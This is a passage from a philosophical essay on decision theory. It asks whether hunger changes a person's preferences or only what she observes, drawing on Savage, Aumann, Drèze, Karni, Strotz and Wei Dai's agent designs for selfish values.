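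The weighing relation ranks {filling} above {refreshing} and {refreshing} above { }, just as B ranks a hungry meal above a walk and a walk above a sated meal. Dietrich and List explain that we can read the model as saying that she has a fixed preference between options as she perceives them, and that a hungry person sees something in a plate of food that a full person doesn't. In A, by contrast, her preferences between a meal and a walk change. Her choices are the same on both readings, and Dietrich and List suggest that we may need psychology to decide between them. The match with B also depends on counting a walk as the same thing to her whether she is hungry or sated, which we can't establish from her choices at noon.

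### Changes in basic wants

In their short philosophical book *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli argue that basic wants do change. They treat a preference as a state of mind that helps cause choices, and call it fundamental if it doesn't rest on any other preference. They think some preferences must be fundamental, because a person's reasons for wanting things can't go on forever or run in a circle. If the eater wants lunch to get rid of the pang, and wants to be rid of the pang for no further reason, her preference for relief is fundamental.

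New information can itself cause a fundamental change. In one of their examples, an outgoing person loses her interest in social events after a letter tells her that someone she loved has died. The letter contains nothing about social events that would make them less worth attending. Similarly, a diner who hears bad news at the table may lose her appetite without learning anything about the food. So when someone's preference changes after she learns something, we still have to ask whether the news gave her a reason to change it, given what she already wanted. A reading of "fine" gives C's eater such a reason.

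Strohmaier and Messerli argue against Stigler and Becker that heroin interferes with the nervous system, and since preferences are states of that system, it would be surprising if heroin left all the fundamental ones unchanged. This is persuasive for addiction but less so for hunger. Hunger affects the brain, but so does reading a gauge, so a change in the eater's brain doesn't show that her basic wants have changed. They also argue that a theory with fixed tastes can end up more complicated than one in which tastes change, and this applies more directly to hunger. To keep the eater's tastes fixed, we had to introduce comfort, a rate at which meals produce it and perhaps a rate at which it wears off. It is simpler to say that she wants food more when she is hungry.

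A theory in which basic wants change can still have rules. Richard Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* includes one, called generalized conditioning, in which a change in one desire spreads to others in an orderly way. Suppose a sated person values soup at 1.5 and salad at 0.5, and thinks she is equally likely to get either, so eating is worth 1 to her. If hunger raises the value of eating to 5 and nothing else about her changes, soup becomes worth 5.5 and salad 4.5. She wants both more and still prefers soup by the same margin. If hunger made her prefer salad, the change would have to start with the particular dishes, not with eating in general.

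In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff criticizes Bradley's model as unrealistic. A separate objection is that the model ignores how similar the options are and where preferences are incomplete. Someone who stops liking salmon will probably stop liking trout too, and someone who is only slightly hungry may have no settled preference between a sandwich and a walk.

### Passing appetites and lasting changes of taste

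Most changes of appetite pass within hours and recur, but others last. Cadilhac and colleagues mention people who become vegetarians for their health, miss bacon at first, and gradually lose their taste for it; hunger doesn't bring that taste back.

In Description B, hunger only moves the eater to another part of a fixed table of values, but when the vegetarian loses her taste for bacon, an entry in the table changes. If bacon was once worth 5 to her when she was hungry and is now worth 1 when she is just as hungry, even a ranking that includes hunger has changed.

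We can look for such a change by waiting until the same feeling returns. If she makes the same choice every time she is equally hungry, we need not suppose that her ranking of feelings and actions has changed. If she is as hungry as before but now refuses the bacon she used to eat, then either that ranking has changed, or she has learned something, or we have left out something else that matters to her. Dietrich and List would look for an explanation in what is salient to her. In their example, someone who has suffered from gallstones starts to care whether food is healthy and stops caring whether it tastes rich. On their account, the weighing relation could stay the same even through a lasting change like this.

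People may also keep the same tastes while learning more about them. We sometimes say that we thought we wanted something and then found it disappointing, as if we had been wrong about what we wanted. On this view, pleasure and disgust are evidence about what we value. A woman who tries ant larvae and enjoys them has learned that she likes them. Someone who disagrees might say that she has learned only what ant larvae taste like, and that it is pointless to ask whether she liked them before she had tried any.

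Cadilhac and colleagues describe a case like this as a real change in preference. A woman who has never heard of turmeric prefers fish to soup. Then she has a delicious soup, learns that it contains turmeric, and comes to prefer soup with turmeric to any fish. They argue that she couldn't have had a preference about turmeric before she had any idea of it. This seems right, but she may well have already had a taste that turmeric suited. It could have been true all along that she would enjoy such a soup if she tried it.

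The same defence is less convincing for bacon. The vegetarian ate it when she was hungry and enjoyed it, and now she wouldn't. If we say that she never really liked it, we have to treat years of enjoyment as a mistake, and we would want other evidence for that, such as that she ate it only to please her father. Discovery is an even less plausible explanation for ordinary changes in appetite, since few people who are hungry at dinner conclude that they were wrong about what they wanted at two o'clock.

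### Can we refute a theory of fixed tastes?

Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis has no direct proof, and even call it trivial in one respect, since it only tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as they can. They defend it by its results. They object that changing tastes offer "endless degrees of freedom", since an economist can always invent a new taste when an explanation fails.

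But commodities and stocks that nobody can observe give us much the same freedom to fit any choice. We chose 5 and 1 as the amounts of comfort from a meal because they matched the eater's choices, and we could just as easily have picked other amounts to match other choices. Strohmaier and Messerli quote Bradley's reply that the assumptions needed to keep tastes constant may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. The model becomes testable if we set the amounts of comfort without using her choices, for instance from the hours since her last meal.

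Dietrich and List face the same charge and answer it in more detail. Their model makes definite predictions once we specify which sets of properties can be salient, which observable situations make them salient, and how the agent weighs them. They add that constraining any one of these can be enough. If at most three properties are ever salient at once, for example, she can sort her options into at most 2³ = 8 levels of preference. That limit doesn't help at noon, when she has only two options and so at most two levels. The link to observable situations is more useful for hunger. Suppose "filling" is salient if and only if she has not eaten for four hours, and keep the weighing relation above. If she then takes the meal an hour after lunch, at least one of these assumptions is wrong. We could still keep the general model and change the four hours, which Dietrich and List accept as a normal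 predicament in science.

Smoking may be a harder case for Stigler and Becker than hunger. Cadilhac and colleagues describe a smoker who quits for her health and a quiet life, still craves cigarettes at first, and after some months develops an aversion to them. If cigarettes are like heroin, a break should restore her capital and make a cigarette more rewarding. If they are like music, her capital could run down during the break, which would explain her loss of interest but not obviously her aversion. Stigler and Becker distinguish the two cases by how demand responds to price, expecting it to be elastic for goods like music and inelastic for goods like heroin. So if smokers hardly react to price, yet lose their craving after months without a cigarette, neither version fits them with tastes held fixed.

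## What choices can and cannot reveal

Many other sets of numbers would fit the eater's choices at noon as well as the numbers in description B do, and some of them describe people who want quite different things. We can call the original eater Ann and compare her with two other people, Beth and Cara.

| | Meal, hungry | Walk, hungry | Meal, sated | Walk, sated | Probability of hunger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
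| Ann | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Beth | 20 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Cara | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Ann, Beth and Cara all eat when hungry and walk when sated. Beth cares four times as much as Ann about what she does when hungry, but expects to be hungry less often. Cara is like Ann, except that hunger makes everything 4 units worse for her.

### What noon choices leave open

If an onlooker offers Ann only a meal and a walk, he learns only which one she prefers. He can learn more by offering gambles. Suppose that Ann, when hungry, finds a bowl of soup exactly as good as a coin toss between the meal and the walk. The soup's value to her is then halfway between 5 and 2, or 3.5. If Beth and Cara feel the same way about the soup, its value to each of them is also halfway between her values for the meal and the walk, which is 14 for Beth and −0.5 for Cara.

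Gambles at noon can fix proportions like these but nothing more. Let u(o,x) be the value of action x after observation o. Then for any positive number a(o) and any number c(o), the utility function

u′(o,x) = a(o) × u(o,x) + c(o)

fits exactly the same noon choices. The numbers a and c can differ between hungry and sated noons because nobody at noon is choosing between being hungry and being sated. We get Beth's utilities from Ann's by setting a(H) = 4, and Cara's by setting c(H) = −4.

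The shift matters a lot to Cara. The best value Ann can get is 5 if she is hungry at noon and 2 if she is sated, so she has a reason to become hungry, perhaps by swimming before lunch. Cara's best values are 1 if she is hungry and 2 if she is sated, so she has a reason to eat a biscuit at eleven. Someone who observed them only at noon would not discover this difference.

### Plans made at breakfast

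Now suppose that they choose at breakfast what they will do at noon in each case. The expected utility of a plan f is

V(f) = p(H) × u(H,f(H)) + p(S) × u(S,f(S)),

where f(H) is what the plan specifies if she is hungry and f(S) what it specifies if she is sated.

| Plan | Ann | Beth | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal if hungry, walk if sated | 3.5 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Meal either way | 3 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Walk either way | 2 | 3.2 | 0 |
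| Walk if hungry, meal if sated | 1.5 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

Beth's values are all 1.6 times Ann's, and Cara's are all 2 lower than Ann's, so the three women rank the plans in the same order. They would also agree on how to rank any plans that included gambles.

If we replace Ann's utilities with a(o)u(o,x) + c(o) and her probabilities with q(o), the value of a plan becomes the sum of q(o)a(o)u(o,f(o)) over the two feelings, plus the sum of q(o)c(o). The second sum is the same for every plan, so c(o) does not affect the ranking. The first sum ranks the plans as before if q(o)a(o) is proportional to Ann's p(o). So choices among advance plans reveal only the products of probability and scale, up to a common factor. For Ann, the product is 0.5 × 1 for each feeling. For Beth, it is 0.2 × 4 for hunger and 0.8 × 1 for satiety, so it is also the same for both feelings.

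We can still learn something from Ann's plans that her noon choices don't reveal. If the values she assigns when hungry were only a fifth as large, she would make the same choices at noon, but at breakfast she would book the walk (1.2) instead of the lunch (1). Someone who books the lunch must either think hunger fairly likely or care a lot about eating when hungry, but we can't tell which. Even this inference assumes dynamic consistency, meaning that she will want to carry out her plan at noon.

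The difference between Ann and Beth matters to anyone who knows better than they do how hungry they will be. Suppose a friend books for them on a day when he knows the chance of hunger is only 10%. For Ann, lunch is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 and the walk 2, so he should book the walk. For Beth, lunch is worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 and the walk 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6, so he should book lunch. He can't tell from their past bookings which of them he is dealing with. The economist Drèze, in a 2018 article, mentions a similar difficulty in medicine, where many people think decisions should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities.

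### Savage's postulates and Aumann's letter

Leonard Savage hoped to recover people's probabilities from their choices. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. He proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain postulates, we can describe her as maximizing expected utility, with a single set of probabilities and a utility function that is the same in every state.

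Savage's third postulate requires that an agent who prefers one consequence to another overall also prefers it in each state that makes any difference to her choices. Ann violates this if we treat her feelings as states and the meal and the walk as consequences. She would rather have the meal in both states than the walk in both states (3 against 2), but she prefers the walk when she is sated.

The game theorist Robert Aumann challenged Savage with a different case in the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which Drèze included in a book of essays in 1987. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works through several versions of it. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, so she would like to know what he thinks of her chances, and a decision theorist offers him bets on the result. But money may not mean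 the same to him if she dies.

In one version, he would become more cautious if she died. A sum of x dollars is worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies, and he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Suppose he can bet either on her death or on an event that has a 10% probability and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, the bet on the less likely event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9, they are worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. He therefore switches bets when the prize changes, as if he had changed his mind about which event is more likely. This violates Savage's fourth postulate, that the size of the prize must not affect which event a person would rather bet on.

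In those cases the violation at least shows that something is wrong. But if Mr Smith would merely enjoy everything half as much after his wife's death, he satisfies all of Savage's postulates. If he thinks she is equally likely to survive or die, his bets give her survival twice the weight of her death, and Savage's method puts her chance of survival at two in three. If nothing would matter to him after her death, the method gives her death a probability of zero.

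Hunger could mislead us in the same ways. Someone might always prefer the same dishes but care twice as much about getting them when she is hungry. Or she might know that a migraine would make her indifferent to everything on the menu. If she doesn't mind which dish we plan to serve her if she gets a migraine, we can't tell whether she expects not to care or thinks she won't get one.

Savage replied to Aumann by redescribing the consequences, so that Mr Smith wins "$50 and the operation has failed" instead of "$50". This is the same step as going from A to B. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory then requires Mr Smith to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Ann would similarly need a preference about having a hungry meal when she is sated. Baccelli also objects that the redescription makes it impossible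 to say that utility depends on the state, which is a version of Broome's emptiness problem.

### Which results count as constant?

Savage's method works only if we know which results are worth the same to a person in every state. In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane show that we can't learn this from her choices. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains their argument with two currencies. Suppose that a pound will buy one dollar if the left wins an election and two dollars if the right wins. A woman gives equal weight to winning a dollar if the left wins and winning a dollar if the right wins. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to her whoever wins, we infer that she thinks each side has a 50% chance. But if we assume that a pound is worth the same to her whoever wins, we infer that she gives the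 right a two-thirds chance, because she gives twice as much weight to winning a pound if the right wins.

The same thing happens with food. Suppose an eater expects to be hungry half the time, and a bowl of stew gives her twice as much comfort when she is hungry as when she is not. Comfort is all she wants from it. An onlooker who assumes that a bowl is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude from her choices that she puts the chance of hunger at two in three. He would get the right answer, one in two, if he assumed instead that a unit of comfort is worth the same in both cases, but to do that he must already know that comfort is what she wants.

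Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls Savage's selection of constant results a convention that no choice could refute. The convention can cause practical problems. An insurer who misjudges a customer's probabilities and utilities may predict her present choices correctly but get her preferences wrong when new information arrives. He could then offer her a revised policy that she is happy to accept but that gives her the wrong incentives.

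Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, uses a different convention, which treats the best result available in each state as equally good and the worst as equally bad. This yields unique probabilities in some cases and a unique range of them in others, without assuming that a given sum of money is equally good in every state. But if the meal and the walk are the only options, Hill's convention gives Ann the wrong probability. The gap between best and worst is 3 when she is hungry and 1 when she is sated. If we make the gaps equal, we have to raise the probability of hunger from 0.5 to 0.75 to keep her ranking of plans. For appetite, it seems no more natural to assume that the best lunch is equally good in both states than to assume that a bowl of stew is equally good in both.

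Baccelli mentions theorists who settle for the products of probability and scale, since these are enough to predict much of what people do. They would be enough for a canteen manager who wants to know how many lunches to cook, but not for the friend who knows that the chance of hunger is 10%.

### Changing the odds of hunger

Mr Smith has no influence on the operation, but an eater can affect whether she is hungry at noon. Drèze and Rustichini (2004), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, say that we can't identify a person's probabilities from her choices when she can't influence the events in question. Decision theorists call such influence "moral hazard", a term borrowed from insurance.

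Suppose Ann has an 80% chance of feeling hungry at noon if she skips breakfast and a 20% chance if she eats it. If breakfast itself is worth nothing to her and she can decide about lunch at noon, skipping breakfast is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 and eating it is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. For Cara, with the same chances, skipping it is worth 1.2 and eating it is worth 1.8. So Ann skips breakfast and Cara eats it, which lets us tell them apart. But if Ann enjoyed breakfast enough to add 2 to its value, she would eat it too. Her choice reflects her attitudes to both breakfast and hunger, and we can't separate the two without further evidence.

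Beth could make the same plans as Ann on each kind of morning if she put the chance of hunger at 50% after skipping breakfast and about 6% after eating it. Drèze's 2018 article suggests a test that separates the two women more clearly by comparing the two kinds of morning. We start with a plan that neither woman likes, a walk if she is hungry and a meal if she is sated. We then improve it by giving her the walk if she is sated and, if she is hungry, a one-in-three chance of a meal instead of the walk. For Ann, this adds 1 to the value of the plan whether she is hungry or sated. For Beth, it adds 4 if she is hungry and 1 if she is sated, so on average it adds 2.5 when she has skipped breakfast and about 1.2 when she has eaten it.

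Suppose a coin toss decides whether each woman gets breakfast, and she can choose whether the improved plan comes with heads or with tails. Ann doesn't mind which. Beth wants it on the mornings without breakfast. How much either woman likes breakfast doesn't affect her choice, because her chance of getting it is the same in both cases. An onlooker who knew none of these numbers could adjust the one-in-three chance until a woman no longer minded, which for Beth would happen at one in twelve. He would then know the scale a(H) relative to a(S), and could work out her probabilities from her plans.

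The test assumes that, given how she feels at noon, whether she had breakfast makes no further difference to the value of lunch. This might not hold, since a pang may be sharper after a missed breakfast than after toast. If so, Ann would also want the improved plan on the mornings without breakfast, and we would mistake her for someone more like Beth. We could record sharp and mild pangs separately, but with three feelings we would need at least three suitably different sets of odds, and we have only two, one for each kind of morning.

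Drèze shows how information can fill such a gap. A sailor faces three possibilities: no storm, a storm that does minor damage, and a storm that breaks his mast. Taking on a crew changes the odds of losing the mast in a storm but not the odds of a storm. Tomorrow's weather forecast will change the odds of a storm. If he can make plans that depend on the forecast, the crew and the forecast together make it possible to identify his probabilities and the relative scales of his utilities from his choices. A monitor that predicted an eater's hunger could serve the same purpose, provided that she knew the probabilities of its readings and that the readings affected neither her feelings nor how much she enjoyed lunch. Drèze assumes that neither actions nor information change what a person wants in a given state, and he concedes that the variety of odds his method needs will be missing in most situations.

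Drèze, in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, gives a theory for people who influence events in ways we don't see. It drops an assumption Aumann made with Francis Anscombe, that when a random device decides between two acts, the person doesn't mind whether it operates before or after she learns the state. An eater who can affect her hunger may well mind. If a coin decides between lunch and a walk, she would like to know the result before breakfast, so that she can skip breakfast if she is getting lunch. But she may have influence even if her choices show no sign of it. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, argues that a person's bets can fit Savage's framework even though she affects the events she is betting on. For example, someone who books lunch may eat less in the morning because she booked it.

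Karni's theory combines actions with observations more generally. A patient gets the result of a cholesterol test, then chooses a diet and an insurance policy. Karni calls the test result an observation and the patient's later state of health an effect. The published version, *A theory of Bayesian decision making with action-dependent subjective probabilities* (Karni, 2011), lets the probabilities depend on the action. The test result may change the patient's beliefs, but the key assumption is that neither the result nor her diet affects how strongly she prefers one payment to another in a given state of health.

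An eater's hunger pang is therefore an observation in Karni's sense only under description C, where it gives her information about her energy. Under A or B, the pang changes how much she wants the meal, so we would have to count it as an effect and use something else, such as a monitor reading, as the observation. We have to decide this before we apply the theory, though the gauge experiment could show that we decided wrongly.

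Karni also relies on payments that exactly compensate Cara for the effect itself, so that she is equally well off whatever happens. A few pounds might make up for an hour of hunger, but perhaps no sum would make up for starving. Drèze's test is less demanding, because it requires only that an improvement be worth the same in every state. *Bayesian decision theory with action-dependent probabilities and risk attitudes* (Karni, 2013) extends the model to people whose attitudes to risk also depend on what they did, such as an eater who becomes more reckless after missing breakfast.

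### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

An eater who can't predict her hunger may want to wait until noon to choose between the meal and the walk. If she pays extra at breakfast for a flexible booking that lets her wait, she presumably expects to want the meal on some days and the walk on others. We can infer this from the booking without watching what she chooses at noon.

The economist David Kreps turned this idea into a theorem in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He assumes that a person can rank all menus consistently and that extra options never make a menu worse. He also assumes that if adding certain options doesn't improve a menu, adding them doesn't improve any larger menu that contains it. We can then describe her as having a list of possible future rankings of the options and valuing a menu by adding up the value of its best option under each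 ranking. Ann's bookings meet these conditions, but a dieter's choices might not, because she may prefer a canteen without cake to the same canteen with cake.

More than one list of future rankings can fit the same choices in Kreps's theorem. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini obtain a unique list by letting people choose among menus of lotteries. They assume that small changes to a menu don't cause jumps in its value, and that mixing two menus with the same third menu doesn't reverse a person's preference between them. The second assumption is reasonable for an eater who waits to see how she feels, but less so for one who wants to know early which menu she will get so that she can decide about breakfast.

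We can learn from the list which rankings she expects to have, but not how likely they are. A menu's value is the average, over her feelings, of the value of the best option it offers, so we get the same products of probability and scale as before. The flexible booking is worth 3.5 to Ann, 5.6 to Beth and 1.5 to Cara, which fits the pattern of their other bookings. We also can't learn from the list which feeling goes with which ranking. It may include one ranking with the meal on top and one with the walk on top, but we still have to find out whether she has the first when she feels a pang.

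In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (2013), David Ahn and Todd Sarver combine Ann's ranking of menus with how often she later chooses each option from them. If Ann takes the meal from the flexible booking on half of all days, we can put the probability of hunger at 0.5 and then work out the scale of her utilities from her bookings. Their key assumption is that she foresees her own choices. If she values adding an option to a menu, she must sometimes take it, and if she sometimes takes it other than to break a tie, she must value adding it.

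An eater who has had many lunches could probably meet this condition, but it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose Beth is hungry half the time but expects to be hungry only 20% of the time, and suppose she makes the same bookings as Ann and takes the meal just as often. Ahn and Sarver's method would then assign her Ann's probabilities and utilities, and we would never discover her mistake. Her bookings can show that she expects to be hungry at noon on some days and sated on others, but not that she expects these in the right proportions. Cara would also look the same as Ann, because a choice between menus isn't a choice between being hungry and being sated.

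### Preferences that nobody can act on

We could instead ask Ann to compare situations that include her feelings. For example, would she prefer a 30% chance of being hungry and eating, with a 70% chance of being sated and walking, or a certainty of being sated and eating? Edi Karni and David Schmeidler base a theorem on such comparisons, and Baccelli sets it out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* The probabilities are part of the question, so Ann's own beliefs about hunger don't affect her answer. Her answers let us put the values she assigns to outcomes when hungry and when sated on a common scale, and we can then use her plans to work out what she believes. This mainly requires her answers to agree with her ordinary choices about what to do under each feeling. The only case left unresolved is complete indifference, and we can still tell that she is indifferent.

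But these comparisons aren't choices, since nobody can choose what she will feel at noon. Baccelli argues that if the person can't influence the relevant events, any complete solution needs comparisons like these. An economist then can't both identify beliefs fully and rely only on choices, and Baccelli would give up relying only on choices.

In his later paper on state-dependent utility, he qualifies part of this, arguing that under certain assumptions choices can identify beliefs even when the person cannot influence events, and that the problem is less serious for people who don't maximize expected utility. He warns that this makes the problem more complex but no less embarrassing. None of this changes the algebra for Ann and Beth, who maximize expected utility and whose plans do not let us separate the products into their factors.

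Hunger adds a difficulty that Mr Smith's case lacks, because an eater's answers can reverse between lunch and dinner, as they did when her friend asked. Suppose that before dinner she gives Ann's values, and that her plans always give hungry and sated noons equal weight. We infer that she puts the chance of hunger at 0.5. After a large lunch, her answers cut both hungry values to a third, so the hungry meal is worth about 1.7 and the hungry walk about 0.7. She now says she would rather be sated and walk. These answers still agree with her choices at noon, so they meet Karni and Schmeidler's condition, but the same calculation now puts the chance of hunger at 0.75. We would wrongly conclude that the large lunch made her expect to be hungry more often, when it only made hunger harder to imagine.

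## Can a consistent planner's preferences depend on observations?

An onlooker could learn something about Ann's wants from the bookings she made at breakfast only if he could assume that she would carry out her plans at noon. If she plans a meal in case she is hungry, and eats when she is hungry, she seems to have had a conditional preference all along, but if she plans one thing and does another, her preference seems to have changed. Comparing people's plans with what they later do can, at best, tell description B from description A only when they depart from their plans, because someone whose preferences change with her observations can still carry out every plan she makes.

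### When a plan survives the observation

At breakfast, Ann values a plan f at p(H) × u(H,f(H)) + p(S) × u(S,f(S)). Suppose she compares two plans that differ only in what she does if she is hungry: f has the meal and g has the walk. The terms for being sated cancel, which leaves

V(f) − V(g) = p(H) × [u(H,M) − u(H,W)].

As long as she thinks hunger is possible, she plans the meal for that case if and only if u(H,M) is greater than u(H,W). She will want to carry out this plan at noon if the ranking she has by then, v_H, also puts the meal above the walk. The same reasoning applies to any feeling and any two actions. So her plans survive if, for every observation o that she thinks possible,

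v_o(x) > v_o(y) if and only if u(o,x) > u(o,y).

If her plans include gambles, matching the order isn't enough. Suppose that at breakfast, for the case where she gets hungry, she values a meal at 5, soup at 3.5 and a walk at 2. She prefers a 60% chance of the meal and a 40% chance of the walk (3.8) to the soup. If hunger raises the soup to 4.5 and changes nothing else, the order stays the same, but she now prefers the soup to the gamble. To keep all such plans, her later utilities may differ from the earlier ones only in their zero point and unit.

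The noon eater can meet this condition under description A if she plans at breakfast to eat at noon if she is hungry and to walk if she is sated. Her ranking changes with what she feels, but she always prefers the action she planned for that feeling. The utilities behind her plan also form a single table of feelings and actions, which is description B. So we can always describe a planner who meets the condition with one fixed ranking, but we can't tell from her plans and choices whether we should.

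An eater who plans with her sated ranking just after breakfast fails the condition, because she plans to walk at noon even if she is hungry then. Feelings affect her noon choices and the first eater's in the same way, but her breakfast ranking did not account for later hunger.

A broken plan doesn't prove that her wants have changed, either. Under description C, she keeps her plans if her wants about energy stay the same and she revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule. She plans to walk if she feels no pang, because the chance that her energy is low is then only 0.1. Suppose that at noon she becomes anxious, without any new evidence, and treats the chance as 0.4. The meal is now worth 0.4 × 5.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.5 to her and the walk 2, so she eats. She still wants what she wanted at breakfast, but she has misjudged the chance that her energy is low.

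### Salad at breakfast, crisps at noon

Suppose a woman plans at breakfast what to eat if she is hungry at noon. She values salad at 4 and crisps at 3, so she plans to eat salad. When she is hungry at noon, she values crisps at 6 and salad at 4, so she eats the crisps. No table of values for each feeling and dish can produce both the plan and the choice, because the entry for crisps when hungry would have to be both lower and higher than the entry for salad when hungry.

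We should first check that her plan distinguished all the cases she can feel. Perhaps half her pangs are fierce and half are mild, and crisps are worth 6 to her after a fierce pang and 0 after a mild one. Crisps are then worth 3 on average, so "salad if hungry" is her best plan if she must treat all pangs alike. A plan to eat crisps after a fierce pang and salad after a mild one would be worth 5. If she eats crisps only after fierce pangs, she is consistent but planned too coarsely. The conflict is real if she prefers crisps every time she is hungry and knows at breakfast that she will.

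Putting more of her history into the options doesn't help. *Aggregating utility across time* points out that even when an outcome includes everything that led up to it, its utility measures somebody's preference at a particular time. Her preferences at breakfast and at noon can differ over the same complete history, in which she wakes, has toast, feels a pang of hunger and eats crisps.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studies conflicts of this kind that arise merely because time passes. He compares two reasons for giving special weight to a glass of champagne next 26 September. The weight stays the same as the day approaches if the reason is that the date is his birthday, but it changes if the reason is how far away the day is.

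Suppose someone gives pleasures a weight of 1 today, 0.5 tomorrow and 0.4 the day after. She can have a dessert worth 6 tomorrow or one worth 10 the day after. Today, these are worth 3 and 4 to her, so she plans to wait. Tomorrow they will be worth 6 and 5, so she will take the smaller one. If the weights were 1, 0.5 and 0.25, each day's delay would halve a dessert's value and she would never change her mind. Strotz proves that, in problems like this, a person who keeps reconsidering her plan is sure to confirm it only if the weight falls by the same proportion with each unit of time.

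Someone who doesn't notice the conflict will keep abandoning her plans, and Strotz calls her a spendthrift. If she does notice, she can commit herself in advance, as Strotz did by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though this earned him less interest. Or she can reject any plan she knows she won't follow and choose the best of the rest. With a 50% chance of hunger, the woman with the crisps would give up as much as 0.5 units at breakfast to have them out of reach at noon. Strotz thinks people don't commit themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and what will be available, and that this uncertainty also leads them to give something up to keep their options open.

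The economist Peter Hammond extended the analysis to other changes of taste in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). In his best-known example, a man's first choice is to try a drug and then stop, his second is never to try it, and his last is to become an addict. Once he has tried it, he will prefer to keep taking it. A "naive" chooser tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict, while a "sophisticated" chooser foresees this and never tries it.

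A sophisticated planner can end up with a dish she likes less than another on offer, both when she plans and when she eats. Suppose the woman is certain to be hungry, and we add a third dish, soup, which is worth 3.5 to her at breakfast and 3 at noon. She must book either the canteen, which has salad and crisps, or a café that has only soup. If she is naive, she books the canteen for the salad and ends up with crisps, which are worth 3 by her breakfast values. If she is sophisticated, she books the café, because she expects that she would choose the crisps at the canteen. But she prefers salad to soup both at breakfast (4 against 3.5) and at noon (4 against 3).

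Changing tastes don't always do such damage. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated consumers of a single good make the same plan and never revise it. Under these conditions, the consumers could have made the same plan with one unchanging utility function, so someone who saw only the plan and its execution could not tell that their tastes had changed.

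### A selfish person and her copy

Consistency is easy in the hunger example because a meal eaten after a pang affects only the version of the eater who felt it, so she can plan for being hungry and being sated separately. The algebra above relied on this to cancel the terms for being sated. Consistency is harder when what a person does after one observation affects someone she might have been, or might have become, had she observed something else.

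Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* uses three designs from the theory of artificial agents to explore how selfishness might work. The first agent cares about its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical agent that seeks to maximize the reward it perceives. The second has fixed preferences about the world that include a detailed description of itself from the start. The third has preferences about the world that change as it observes things. It begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. The third agent's preferences therefore depend on its observations in a strict sense, while the first agent's preferences are about observations but need not change with them.

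Dai argues that the first and third designs are not "reflectively consistent", meaning that an agent with either design would want to replace its own way of choosing. The test is a puzzle called the counterfactual mugging. A stranger who can reliably predict people's choices tosses a coin. On tails, he asks for $100. On heads, he pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, being a person who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying just loses $100, and Dai expects both agents to refuse.

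When a reader objected that the mugging may have no right answer, Dai offered a simpler case. An egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2 units, since both copies are equally her future self. After the copying, the copy that chooses takes the 1 unit because it is also an egoist.

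If we write the chooser's pleasure first and the other copy's second, taking leads to (1, 0) and giving leads to (0, 2). Before she is copied, the egoist ranks (0, 2) higher, whether she adds up her two future selves' pleasures or averages them. The chooser counts only the first number and ranks (1, 0) higher. Both know what each action would do to each copy, so the chooser has learned nothing about the two outcomes. To fit both preferences, a single ranking would have to place (1, 0) both below and above (0, 2).

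We can't fix this by adding the chooser's observation to the description, as we did with the pang. The egoist already knew that one copy would find itself choosing, and her plan for that observation was to give.

Before the copying, there was no hidden fact about which copy she was, unless we suppose that only one of the two would really be her. Without that assumption, she can't say that she wanted pleasure for herself all along and has only found out which copy she is. One of Dai's readers suggests that a person's wants could point to whoever has them, as a position stored in a computer's memory refers to that computer's files. This explains how people can be selfish without being born with a description of themselves. It doesn't remove the conflict, because after the copying the same pointer picks out a different person in each copy, so the ranking of (1, 0) and (0, 2) reverses even though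 the words "pleasure for me" stay the same.

An agent of the second design avoids the problem. Its choice is the same before and after observing: it gives if the description built into its wants covers both copies, and takes if the description covers only the chooser. Dai doubts that people began this way, but suggests that they might turn themselves into such agents later. An agent of the third design would do so by freezing its current wants. A person might instead think the changes were a mistake and try to rewind her wants to what they were before. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all. Dai doesn't choose between freezing and rewinding. Consistency doesn't settle the choice, since she would stick to her future plans either way. The woman with the crisps could similarly become consistent by always wanting salad or always wanting crisps.

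### Wants about what one would otherwise have wanted

The planner's algebra can also fail because a person cares about what happens in the other case, even if her actions have no effect on it. A hungry person doesn't usually mind whether she would have eaten if she had been full. But a mother who loves her daughter wants the child to be fed, and also wants it to be true that the child would have been fed even if the mother had never come to love her.

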